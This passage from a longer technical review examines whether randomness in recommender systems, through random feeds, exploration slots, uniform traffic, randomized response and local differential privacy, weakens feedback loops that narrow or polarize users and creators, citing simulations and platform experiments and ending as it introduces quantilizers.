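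These scores require knowledge of users' preferences, which no platform has. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict how preferences change, using only simulated users' feeds and choices. A recommender trained on this model's predictions did nearly as well, with 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three scores. The predictions made the unpenalised long-term recommender look better than it was, but did not change the recommenders' ranking. About half of the training data came from a feed that was random 80% of the time, so the data included users' reactions to something close to the random baseline. A platform that has only ever ranked by engagement would lack such data, but it could collect some by running a small random feed, even if it never planned to show most users random videos.

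A random feed is neutral in the sense that the recommender's goal has no influence on what appears, but users' interests can still drift. In the simulation, users with a random feed drifted mostly toward 80°, even though the catalogue had equal amounts of content in every direction. In a real catalogue, the random feed would also reflect whatever creators upload most. And someone who sees a handful of random videos out of millions knows far less than the fully informed person Carroll and colleagues had in mind.

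They acknowledge that their method may penalise harmless changes. If a good recommendation leads someone to discover jazz, the method counts this as a deviation from both the person's original preferences and the random baseline. They compare a recommender with several baselines, which is safer than relying on the random feed alone but still favours people who stay roughly as they were.

### When users favour what they already like

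Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, put more of the blame on users' own confirmation bias, the tendency to welcome what agrees with existing preferences and dismiss the rest. In their model, s measures how well an item matches a user, from −1 to 1, and the chance of a positive reaction is:

(1 + s)^β / ((1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β)

The strength of the bias is β. An item with a weak match of 0.2 gets a positive reaction 60% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 5, the value in most of the simulations. After each round, the user's interests move toward the items they liked and away from those they disliked.

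A simplified version of this update, which holds when interests are weak, shows why randomness may not help. If users have no general tendency to be kind or harsh, then:

new interest in a category = old interest × (1 + η · β · the category's share of the catalogue)

Here η is the speed at which interests change. The formula doesn't depend on how random the recommendations are. Suppose the catalogue is 80% football and 20% cookery, η is 0.01 and β is 5. Interest in football grows by 4% a round and interest in cookery by 1%. A user who starts with equal, weak interest in both will be about 4.3 times as interested in football as in cookery after 50 rounds. With a random feed, the user sees a varied list every day, but their interests still narrow because they see more football and react well to it.

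In the full simulations, randomness does have an effect, but not always the expected one. More personalized recommendations made each user's list less varied. Polarization, which Tang and colleagues measure by how unevenly users are spread apart, was highest at moderate personalization and lower at both extremes. A platform that moved from strong to moderate personalization could therefore give each user more variety while making users as a whole more polarized.

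These two outcomes need separate measures. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can widen the range of items each person explores while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. The remedies that Tang and colleagues tested show a similar split. In each cell, the first figure is for data from Ciao and the second is for data from Epinions, both review sites.

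| Remedy | Gain in variety | Change in accuracy | Fall in polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness for users with narrow interests | 6.6% / 6.7% | −2.4% / −3.7% | 9.9% / 2.1% |
| More weight on dislikes | 5.7% / 6.4% | −2.1% / −2.7% | 5.4% / 1.3% |
| Re-ranking to avoid similar items | 15.5% / 7.4% | −0.6% / +3.3% | 1.4% / −0.4% |
| Less weight on friends with extreme interests | 5.5% / 11.8% | −7.9% / −4.9% | 10.0% / 12.7% |

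Only the first remedy uses randomness. Re-ranking, which penalises items that resemble those already on the list, increased variety more and reduced accuracy less, but had almost no effect on polarization. The last remedy works because the simulated platform bases its recommendations partly on what a user's friends like.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how much variety reduces accuracy. Tang and colleagues count a recommendation as accurate if its match with the user's current interests is above 0.7. Someone who likes three categories equally has a match of only 0.58 with an item from any of them, so hardly any recommendation to them can count as accurate. The same recommender therefore scores higher as users' interests narrow.

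### Experiments on people

These models rest on assumptions about the user behaviour that determines whether random recommendations are useful. Experiments can test some of these assumptions, though mostly over short periods.

People's ratings respond to what they have just seen. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had online workers rate comics from five series on a nine-point scale, in a session that took less than half an hour. Two groups saw each series equally often but in a different order, and their average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). This difference contradicts the assumption in standard bandit algorithms that tastes are fixed. But it is not evidence for runaway interest in particular, because repetition can also bore people, as it does for the items with negative increments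 in DeepMind's simulation.

In a large test of political filter bubbles, recommendations changed what people watched much more than they changed people's opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four real YouTube recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

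Slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Clicking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so most of this change may reflect which videos were offered. Political attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the whole sequence of videos, and making it steadily more extreme had no detectable effect on attitudes.

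When moderates had slanted lists, the side of the randomly assigned first video influenced which videos they chose later, but this influence disappeared when the lists were balanced. A fair coin would similarly keep an early accident from shaping later outcomes in the urn model, although the researchers balanced the lists deliberately rather than drawing them at random.

Participants also favoured their own side by 4 to 5 percentage points more than if they had clicked at random. This confirmation bias looks modest compared with the strong reactions Tang and colleagues assume. The comparison is rough because people had to guess a video's slant from its thumbnail and often guessed wrong. The average session lasted only 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or among a small group of susceptible people.

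YouTube's actual recommender may adapt quickly when a user's interests change. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate users' choices from the site's influence. When a partisan account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting its earlier preferences within about 30 videos, although the homepage changed more slowly. They conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have a moderating effect, if any. If so, YouTube would have less of a runaway feedback loop for random videos to interrupt than DeepMind's model does.

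Longer experiments on the social network X did find changes in attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants who saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms felt colder toward the other party. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave active US users either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the researchers found a rise of 4.7 percentage points in the share who prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, and of 5.5 points in the share who considered the investigations into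 Donald Trump unacceptable. They detected no effect on partisanship.

These experiments show that a feed can change opinions within weeks, but they don't show that clicks and interests reinforce each other. According to Nature Asia's summary of the findings, X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. A feed with a fixed slant could therefore have had a similar effect.

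Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on people's views. Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram similarly found no effect on political attitudes from a chronological feed during the 2020 election. On X, the algorithm had also led people to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If a platform introduces random recommendations after years of personalised ranking, the accounts its users already follow may preserve much of the old ranking's effect.

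## Random exposure on platforms whose creators respond

Creators notice which videos find an audience, so showing users unfamiliar videos can change the catalogue as well as the viewers. In live experiments at Google, such exposure helped many more videos succeed, but it may be harmful in the long run. In a mathematical model published the same year, all users and creators end up in one or two camps if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user.

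### Splitting the videos as well as the users

Companies usually test a change to a recommender with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests miss much of the benefit of exploration. Showing people videos they may not like often lowers engagement at first. The benefit comes later, once some of those videos have found an audience, and both groups share it because they use the same catalogue. If exploration turns up an excellent cooking video, the old recommender soon learns that people like it and shows it to the comparison group too.

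Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users see only one 5% slice of the catalogue, with exploration, while another 5% see only a different 5% slice, without exploration. All of a creator's videos go into the same slice, so success in one group cannot affect the other. The shares of users and videos have to match, because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, their views would be spread too thinly to change it much.

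The test ran on a short-video platform with billions of users. On the exploring side, the feed reserved some places for videos that were new or had received few positive interactions. A video lost access to these places once it passed a set number of positive interactions, and the results in the table count only interactions after that point.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Time allowed | Increase in videos passing this mark |
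|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase stayed near 50% up to the ten-million mark. It would have shrunk at the higher marks if the reserved places had mostly helped mediocre videos. The gap in the seven-day counts also widened during the experiment, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators on the exploring side making more videos that found an audience.

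The system selected candidates for the reserved places by their similarity to what each user had watched before, and the usual ranking model then ordered them, so the places were not filled at random. The experiment shows what a platform gains by offering unproven videos to people who will probably enjoy them. A uniform draw from the whole catalogue would probably have produced fewer successes, since most viewers would have had little interest in the videos.

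### Thompson sampling

Su and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which relies on chance more directly because it ranks videos by randomly drawn estimates of their scores. These estimates vary more widely for videos the system has less information about.

Suppose a user has an estimated 60% chance of finishing a well-known video, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a 50% chance of finishing a new one, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The new video gets the higher guess about one time in six. If more data leaves the new video's estimate at 50% but cuts its standard deviation to 3 points, it gets the higher guess less than one time in 1,000. The system therefore experiments mostly with videos it has little data on, and experiments less as it collects more data.

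In a six-week test on 0.3% of the platform's traffic, users who got this ranking responded positively to 1.25% more topics each. Their positive interactions with recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. In a separate test that split both users and videos, the ranking increased the number of videos that passed 100 interactions in seven days by 5.3%, compared with 119.4% for the reserved places. The ranking, which relied on chance, had a much smaller measured effect, but the two methods may have given new videos very different amounts of exposure, so the results are not a fair comparison of chance and matching.

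Exploration also improved the training data. Su and colleagues trained one model on records from a feed with Thompson sampling and another on records from the usual feed, then used both to rank videos without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory data, and the difference grew over three months. This is direct evidence that randomness can weaken the model loop on a real platform.

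### Satisfied users and the platform's own goal

The main measure was the number of people each day who had at least one satisfying interaction, as predicted by a model of survey answers. To test whether a larger catalogue raises this number, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in a test group for four weeks. The number of satisfied users fell by an amount that grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that gained an audience.

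They infer that exploration satisfies more users in the long run by enlarging that number, though they warn that the benefit may level off. This inference has a gap because creators had no reason to react. Each user lost a different set of videos, so no video disappeared from the platform. Removing videos that already have an audience may also matter more than adding new ones.

Satisfaction is a better proxy than clicks, but the number of satisfied daily users still rises when more people open the app, so exploration also served the platform's objective.

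A campaign against late-night viewing shows how this can work against users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave extra ranking points to short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, until a user had received one of them. During the campaign, late-night use still rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks.

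Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it showed them more after their reactions to the reminders revealed this. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and one boosted video per person seems a small cause for such a lasting effect. The platform also chose the videos deliberately. But random exposure could reveal unmet demand in the same way, and if the recommender's score rewards time spent, users who wanted to sleep would be worse off.

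### Creators who follow their audience

Google's experiments counted successful videos but did not measure whether they became more alike. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied that possibility mathematically in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. Their model represents each user's taste and each creator's style as a direction in a many-dimensional space. The match between two directions runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

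In each round, the system recommends one creator to every user. Users move toward a creator they like and away from one they dislike, much as they do in models of interest drift that leave out creators. Here, creators also move toward users who liked their work and away from users who did not.

Lin and colleagues prove that almost every starting arrangement ends either in consensus, with everyone pointing in nearly the same direction, or in two opposite camps. The main condition is that each creator has at least a fixed probability p₀, however small, of reaching each user in every round. The theorem also requires every liked or disliked video to have at least a minimum effect on the user. Users' step size must be below 1/2, and creators' step size must be at most half the product of users' step size and that minimum effect.

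The proof begins with the fact that the system can't leave a polarized state. A user in one camp moves toward that camp's creators and away from the opposite camp's, so the user stays in the same camp. The same holds for creators.

Lin and colleagues show that from almost any arrangement, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such a state. They prove this by adding creators one at a time. Once a sequence has brought all users and all but one of the creators into camps, further recommendations can draw the last creator into a camp and bring back any users displaced along the way.

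Suppose this sequence takes T rounds and there are m users. Each user gets the required recommendation with probability at least p₀, so the chance that all of them get the right ones throughout is at least p₀^(mT). The chance that the system has still not polarized after K stretches of T rounds is therefore at most:

(1 − p₀^(mT))^K

This shrinks toward zero as K grows, even if p₀ is tiny. Chance will eventually produce a sequence that leads to polarization, even if the system is not designed to cause it.

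### Uniform traffic and the top k

Uniform traffic is a small share of recommendations drawn with equal probability from the whole catalogue. Lin and colleagues report that Yahoo and Kuaishou, the company behind the video app Kwai, have added a little random traffic to their recommendations. This gives engineers data on neglected items, and the known selection probabilities allow for inverse-probability weighting. It also meets the theorem's main condition, because if 1% of traffic is uniform and there are n creators, each creator reaches each user with probability at least 0.01/n.

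Random exposure is risky because it gives creators the same audience. A jazz musician and a football commentator who both perform for a random cross-section of users get similar reactions and adjust in similar directions, whereas they have little reason to become alike if each performs mainly for fans. In simulations with 50 creators and 100 users, polarization happened faster when feeds were less personalized.

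A feed that recommends only the k creators closest to each user can avoid polarization, because no other creator can reach that user. With 50 creators and k = 10, for example, five groups of ten creators can form, each with its own users and no recommendations between groups. Lin and colleagues prove that such groups are stable once formed, but not that they will form. In their simulations, however, a smaller k led to less polarization.

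Their polarization measure is the average absolute value of the match between each pair of creators. It equals 1 if every pair points in the same or opposite directions.

| Creators available to each user (k) | Polarization among creators | Variety in each user's feed | Match with users' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
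| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Fifty creators with random styles would score about 0.27, so at k = 1 the creators remained roughly as varied as they were at the start, but this setting leaves each user's feed with almost no variety. Even the 0.42 at k = 50 is a poor sort of variety, because if the two camps are equally large, it corresponds to a feed with 88% of its content from the user's own camp, 12% from the opposite camp and nothing in between.

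Simulations that started from real film ratings gave similar results. Polarization reached 1.00 with all 2,000 creators and 0.27 with only the closest 100. But some filters made little difference. In the smaller simulation, removing only the creators a user would dislike still led to polarization of 0.97, while a much stricter filter lowered it to 0.30.

A top-k feed can still choose at random among the k creators who most closely match a user. In this model, polarization depends on how many creators the system chooses from, and choosing at random among the closest matches does not cause the same convergence as choosing at random from the whole catalogue.

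### Individual and collective diversity

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person sees or buys, and collective diversity is the variety across the whole platform. In Lin and colleagues' model, a small k preserves collective diversity but reduces individual diversity. The reverse occurred in simulations of online shopping.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers, retraining the recommenders every month. They varied the share of purchases that followed a recommendation from none to all. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them.

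As customers relied more on recommendations, the Gini coefficient for an individual's purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. With most recommenders, total sales also became more concentrated. LightGCN caused the largest loss of collective diversity, 28%. It recommended only the 20 most popular product categories, so each customer's purchases became more even while everyone bought much the same things. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, produced the largest gain in individual diversity and left collective diversity about the same as it would have been without recommendations.

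The gains for individuals are less impressive than they sound, because the measure covers only items a customer has already bought. A customer who goes from buying nine coffees and one tea to buying five of each counts as more diverse without having tried anything new.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a follow-up by the same group, tracked simulated Amazon customers and Last.fm music listeners month by month. Individual diversity fell over time under every recommender and at every level of reliance on recommendations. Greater reliance meant more diversity at the start but did not prevent the decline. Diversity fell even when users ignored the recommender, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulation assumes that when users choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are things they already consume most often, which probably contributes to the decline.

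Neither shopping simulation includes creators who change what they make, and neither tests random exposure as a remedy. But the difference between individual and collective diversity helps reconcile Google's results with the theorem. A 50% increase in successful videos could consist of more videos of the same few kinds, and a user can explore 1.25% more topics while creators grow more alike. Google could test for this by comparing how much videos differ from one another on each side of a split experiment.

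### How far the theorem applies to real platforms

The theorem does not establish how long polarization takes, which Lin and colleagues leave as an open question. The bound in the proof is of little help because, with 100 users and 50 equally likely creators, the chance that a single round delivers one particular set of recommendations is about 1 in 10^170. The simulations polarized within 1,000 rounds because many different sequences lead to the same outcome.

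A real platform could take far longer. With ten million creators and 1% uniform traffic, a user would see any particular creator through that traffic about once in a billion videos. Luo and colleagues report that a typical user of the Chinese platform receives about 400 videos a day, so this would happen about once in 7,000 years. Polarization would still be guaranteed eventually, but a small uniform share might have no noticeable effect during the life of the platform. Lin and colleagues base their warning about uniform traffic on the theorem and did not simulate such a small share.

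People may also change less than they do in Lin and colleagues' model. When Lin and colleagues kept some of the users' features fixed, as age would be, polarization was weaker, and they suggest this as one reason real platforms are less polarized than the theorem predicts. Creators may also hold on to their views. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models creators whose previous stance limits how far feedback moves them. In Lin and colleagues' model, creators also cannot win over an audience by making better videos in the same style, and nobody joins or leaves the platform.

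The case for guaranteed exposure is stronger when creators can leave. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators, one with broad appeal, one whose niche videos a small group loves, and one whose poor videos no group prefers. If everyone sees only their best match, the first creator gets 200 of every 210 showings, the second gets 10 and the third gets none, so the second and third will probably quit. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum exposure keeps the niche creator on the platform, but it also forces users to see the poor videos.

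Kuaishou tries to avoid this drawback by choosing the audience for each new video. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system the company built for Kwai, which has over 100 million users and over 10 million creators. The system sets aside 2% of all showings for its own picks and selects 200 users for each new video. When selecting users, it gives likes and comments more weight than watch time because creators can see only the likes and comments.

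In a 21-day test that split both users and creators, the number of creators posting each day gradually rose to 2.9% above its level under the previous system, which already favoured new videos. Chen and colleagues report no loss in users' activity or watch time. The test confirms that creators respond to exposure by posting more often, but it did not measure whether the variety of their videos changed.

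Lin and colleagues note that such a programme meets the theorem's condition if it gives every new video random exposure and creators keep publishing, because each creator then always has a chance of reaching any user. It may not meet the condition if it guarantees exposure to each creator rather than each video, and the guarantee ends after a certain number of showings. Google, with its reserved places, and Kwai, with its 200 viewers, both choose users who are likely to be interested, so their programmes are more like a top-k feed than like uniform traffic.

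## Randomized response, or noise in what users reveal

A platform that adds random recommendations still sees exactly how each user reacts to them. Randomized response instead sometimes replaces a user's true answer with a random one before the platform receives it. The method comes from opinion surveys, where people often lie about embarrassing matters or refuse to answer. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* that people would cooperate more if the interviewer could not be sure what their answers meant.

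### Warner's spinner and the two coins

Warner wanted to estimate what share of a population belongs to a sensitive group A, with everyone else in group B. Each person gets a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B the rest of the time. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group. If the true share of A is π, the chance of a "yes" is:

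π · p + (1 − π) · (1 − p)

The interviewer knows p and can work out π from the share of "yes" answers. If p is 1/2, everyone says "yes" half the time and the answers reveal nothing. If p is 1, the method is the same as asking directly.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version with two coins. The person secretly flips the first coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip the second coin and answer "yes" or "no" depending on how it lands.

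- chance that a member of the group says "yes" = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4
- chance that anyone else says "yes" = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Warner's spinner gives the same chances when p is 3/4. If Y is the overall share of "yes" answers, then Y = 1/4 + π/2, which gives the estimate:

π = 2 × (Y − 1/4)

Suppose 10,000 people take part and the true share is 20%. About 3,500 say "yes", and the formula returns 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 20%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.40 percentage points. With the coins, it is 2 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 10,000), or 0.95 points. The survey with the coins would need about 57,000 people to match the precision of the direct question.

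This penalty is larger for rare traits. A coin-flip survey needs four times as many people as a direct survey if the true share is 50%, but about 77 times as many if it is 1%. The noise therefore hides unusual tastes from a platform's statistics much more than common ones.

The coins can still give a more accurate estimate than a direct question if people lie when asked directly. In the example, they do so once more than about 4% of the group's members deny belonging to it. This assumes that everyone follows the coins honestly, which Warner thought should be tested by experiment.

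### The privacy parameter

A "yes" is three times as likely from a member as from a non-member, so a single answer can change the odds of membership by at most a factor of 3. An observer who puts the chance of membership at 20% would raise it to 43% after a "yes" and lower it to 8% after a "no". The limit of 3 holds whatever else the observer knows about the person.

Local differential privacy is the general form of this guarantee. A method M of randomizing answers satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two true values x and x′ and any set S of possible reports:

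P[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) is in S]

"Local" means that noise is added to each person's data before anyone pools it. With two coins, e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. This is a bound on a ratio of probabilities, like the one a quantilizer places on its actions, but it compares two possible truths about a person.

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The table applies different values of ε to a yes-or-no question and gives the standard error for the same 10,000 people.

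| ε | Chance of a true answer | Most that one answer can multiply the odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.04 points |
| ln 3 | 75% | 3 | 0.95 points |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 0.46 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 | 0.41 points |

It also matters who adds the noise. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses randomized response when it checks whether its AI systems treat ethnic groups fairly. About 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Before a test, software keeps each member's true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5) and otherwise picks one of the other five. At an ε of 1, it would keep about 35% of the true categories. LinkedIn still holds the true answers, so the noise protects members from people who see the test data but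 not from the company. To limit what a platform can tailor to a person, that person's own device has to add the noise.

### How repeated answers wear the protection away

If someone answers the same question ten times, flipping the coins again each time, ten "yes" answers multiply the odds that the true answer is "yes" by 3^10, or 59,049. Even a more typical result of seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers multiplies the odds by 81, which raises an observer's estimate from 20% to 95%. In general, the ε values of separate answers add up.

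Google's RAPPOR, built by Erlingsson and colleagues, counters this by fixing the noise once. In 2014 Chrome was using it on a limited basis, among users who had agreed to share statistics. Google wanted to know, for example, how often malicious software had changed people's settings. For a yes-or-no fact, the browser randomizes the true answer once, stores the result and uses it in place of the truth from then on. If it uses the two coins, someone who collects a million reports can learn the stored answer, but that answer still has a one-in-four chance of being false.

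RAPPOR turns text, such as a web address, into a row of bits and randomizes each bit in this way. Because the stored row could identify a browser, the software also adds fresh noise to every report. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that details such as timestamps may reveal more about a person than the answers do.

Fixed noise works less well when the true value keeps changing. An extreme example is a person who reports their age in days every day. Each new value gets its own noise, but the values are so closely related that the reports together reveal the person's age. One suggested remedy is for the operator to stop collecting after a certain number of reports or increase the noise exponentially.

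Video feeds have a similar problem, because a user's reactions to 100 cooking videos all reveal the same taste. To keep the total ε at 1, each reaction could have an ε of only 0.01, and the device would report the truth 50.25% of the time. Chatbot companies also face this problem when they train on people's ratings of answers. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomized response loses much of its usefulness when each person gives many ratings and the method has to protect all of them together instead of each one separately.

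### What the noise does to a feedback loop

Suppose 2,000 of a feed's 10,000 users are prone to gambling, and the feed's operator earns more by showing them betting clips. If the operator knows who they are, it can target all 2,000 and nobody else. If it has only one two-coin answer from each user, it can target the 3,500 who answered "yes", of whom 1,500 are prone to gambling and 2,000 are not. The noise protects a quarter of the vulnerable users, but it also exposes 2,000 other people to betting clips they would not otherwise have seen.

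Fresh noise on every click gives less protection because the feed can average it out. In DeepMind's 2019 model of drifting interests, a user clicks on an item 73% of the time if their interest in it is 1 and 50% of the time if it is 0. Two-coin noise changes the recorded rates to 62% and 50%. The feed then needs about four times as many showings to identify which item the user prefers, after which it can tailor its choices as before. The noise therefore delays the individual loop, in which recommendations change the user's own tastes, but doesn't prevent it.

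If the device fixed its noise once for each broad interest, the feed could not average it out. But a quarter of users would then have the wrong answer on record for any given interest. Repeated clicks would never correct it, so a cooking fan could keep getting football.

Randomized response is also meant to keep population statistics accurate. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) notes that RAPPOR can precisely estimate how common each value is while protecting individuals. Suppose a misleading thumbnail raises a video's click rate from 10% to 12%. If a platform shows the old and new thumbnails to 100,000 users each and receives one two-coin report per user, it can measure the 2-point difference with a standard error of about 0.41 percentage points. It can then show the misleading thumbnail to everyone. User-side noise therefore does little to reduce optimization pressure when the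 same trick works on most people.

The noise also doesn't supply the data missing from the model loop, in which a system learns only about what it has already shown. In the cooking app, nobody would have tried the nine hidden recipes even if users randomized their reports about the soup. And because the share of "yes" reports rises steadily with the true share of "yes" answers, an app that ranks recipes by noisy clicks will, on average, put them in the same order as before.

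### What recommenders lose, and for whom

Noise in users' data makes recommendations worse, sometimes much worse. Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, trained three recommenders on records of films, music and groceries. They kept each item a user liked with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and added random items the user had not liked. At an ε of 0.1, nearly half of the "likes" were false. The recommenders then found at least 37% fewer of the films users really liked, 48% fewer of the music artists and 57% fewer of the groceries.

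They also recommended more popular items, and this affected people with unusual tastes most. With one recommender on the grocery data, users who preferred unpopular products already got recommendations that were 141% more popular than their own choices. At an ε of 0.1, the figure rose to 497%. For users with mainstream tastes, it rose from 8% to 124%. When noise obscures a person's clicks, they get what everyone else likes, so the noise may itself narrow what people are shown.

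Parsarad and Wagner's later study, *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025), did not find this increase in popularity bias. It tested four recommenders on film ratings and Yelp reviews of local businesses, and popularity bias with local noise mostly stayed close to its level without noise. The results may differ because the studies used different recommenders or because they tuned them differently. Parsarad and Wagner retuned each recommender for noisy data, while the 2024 study kept settings chosen on clean data. A platform that introduces noise could probably avoid some of the harm by retuning its system.

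In both studies, people with niche tastes got the worst results in most cases. But in the 2025 study, reducing the noise below a certain level did little to improve their rankings, which suggests that noise is only part of the cause.

Randomized response may also add little practical privacy despite the loss of accuracy. In *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026) replaced some of each user's film ratings with random ratings of films the user had not rated. They then trained a separate program to guess users' gender from the noisy ratings. The accuracy figures below weight men and women equally, so random guessing would score 50%.

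| ε | Increase in rating error | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 74.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 74.4% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 10.4% | 71.8% |

The average user in this dataset had rated about 165 films, so the noise on each rating did little to hide the overall pattern. Randomizing only the 70% of ratings most typical of a user's gender hid this pattern better than randomizing all of them. However, someone has to know users' genders to work out which ratings are typical, which partly defeats the purpose. The results for a second dataset, of book ratings, are too irregular to interpret. Error fell by 37% at an ε of 2 and rose by 28% at 0.1.

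Some systems keep the raw data on users' devices and add noise to the model updates the devices send. *FastPFRec* (2026) reports that such noise lowered ranking quality by about 4% on the Gowalla dataset. This loss is not directly comparable with the others, because the noise affects the model's parameters rather than users' answers.

### Language models trained on noisy opinions

Companies often train chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, tested the effect of flipping some of these marks at random. They used 161,000 dialogues collected by Anthropic and several small open models. Without noise, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters favoured the answer people preferred in 66.2% of test pairs. This fell to 62.7% at an ε of 1, which flips 27% of the marks, and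 to 59.0% at an ε of 0.5. Guessing would score 50%, so at an ε of 1 the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over chance.

The strength of the model's preference fell much further, with the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers dropping by 71% at an ε of 1. This may reduce optimization pressure slightly, because the model concentrates less on whatever people marked as better. The paper's own method, which adds the noise during training, reached 64.9% at the same ε. But the company running the training sees the true marks, so this method doesn't limit what the company can infer about the people who made them.

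Another experiment comes closer to measuring narrowing. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion questions. They scored how closely its answers matched the human ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. Randomized response lowered the trained model's score to 0.748 at an ε of 1, but only to 0.836 at an ε of 5.

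The noise also affected how varied the answers were. On average, 58% of people chose the most common answer to a question. Models trained with little noise gave their top answer a probability of 75%, which made opinion look more uniform than it was. Strong noise prevented this by lowering the probability to below 51%, but it made opinion look more divided than it was, because random answers favour no option. In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues randomized the typical answer of a whole group instead of having each user randomize their own answer.

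All of these experiments train a model once and then measure the result. Nobody appears to have tested whether noise on the user's side reduces manipulation or narrowing when a system keeps learning from the people it influences. *Position Paper on Simulating Privacy Dynamics in Recommender Systems* (2021) noted that simulations of feedback loops left out privacy and that research on protecting users' data covered only static settings. Carroll and colleagues' simulation of preference shifts could test this if its simulated users randomized the choices they reported.

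## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options

Even with noise in users' answers, a system can choose whatever scores highest on the data it receives. A quantilizer randomizes that choice. It ranks the available actions by a proxy and picks at random from the best of them, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an action is chosen. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

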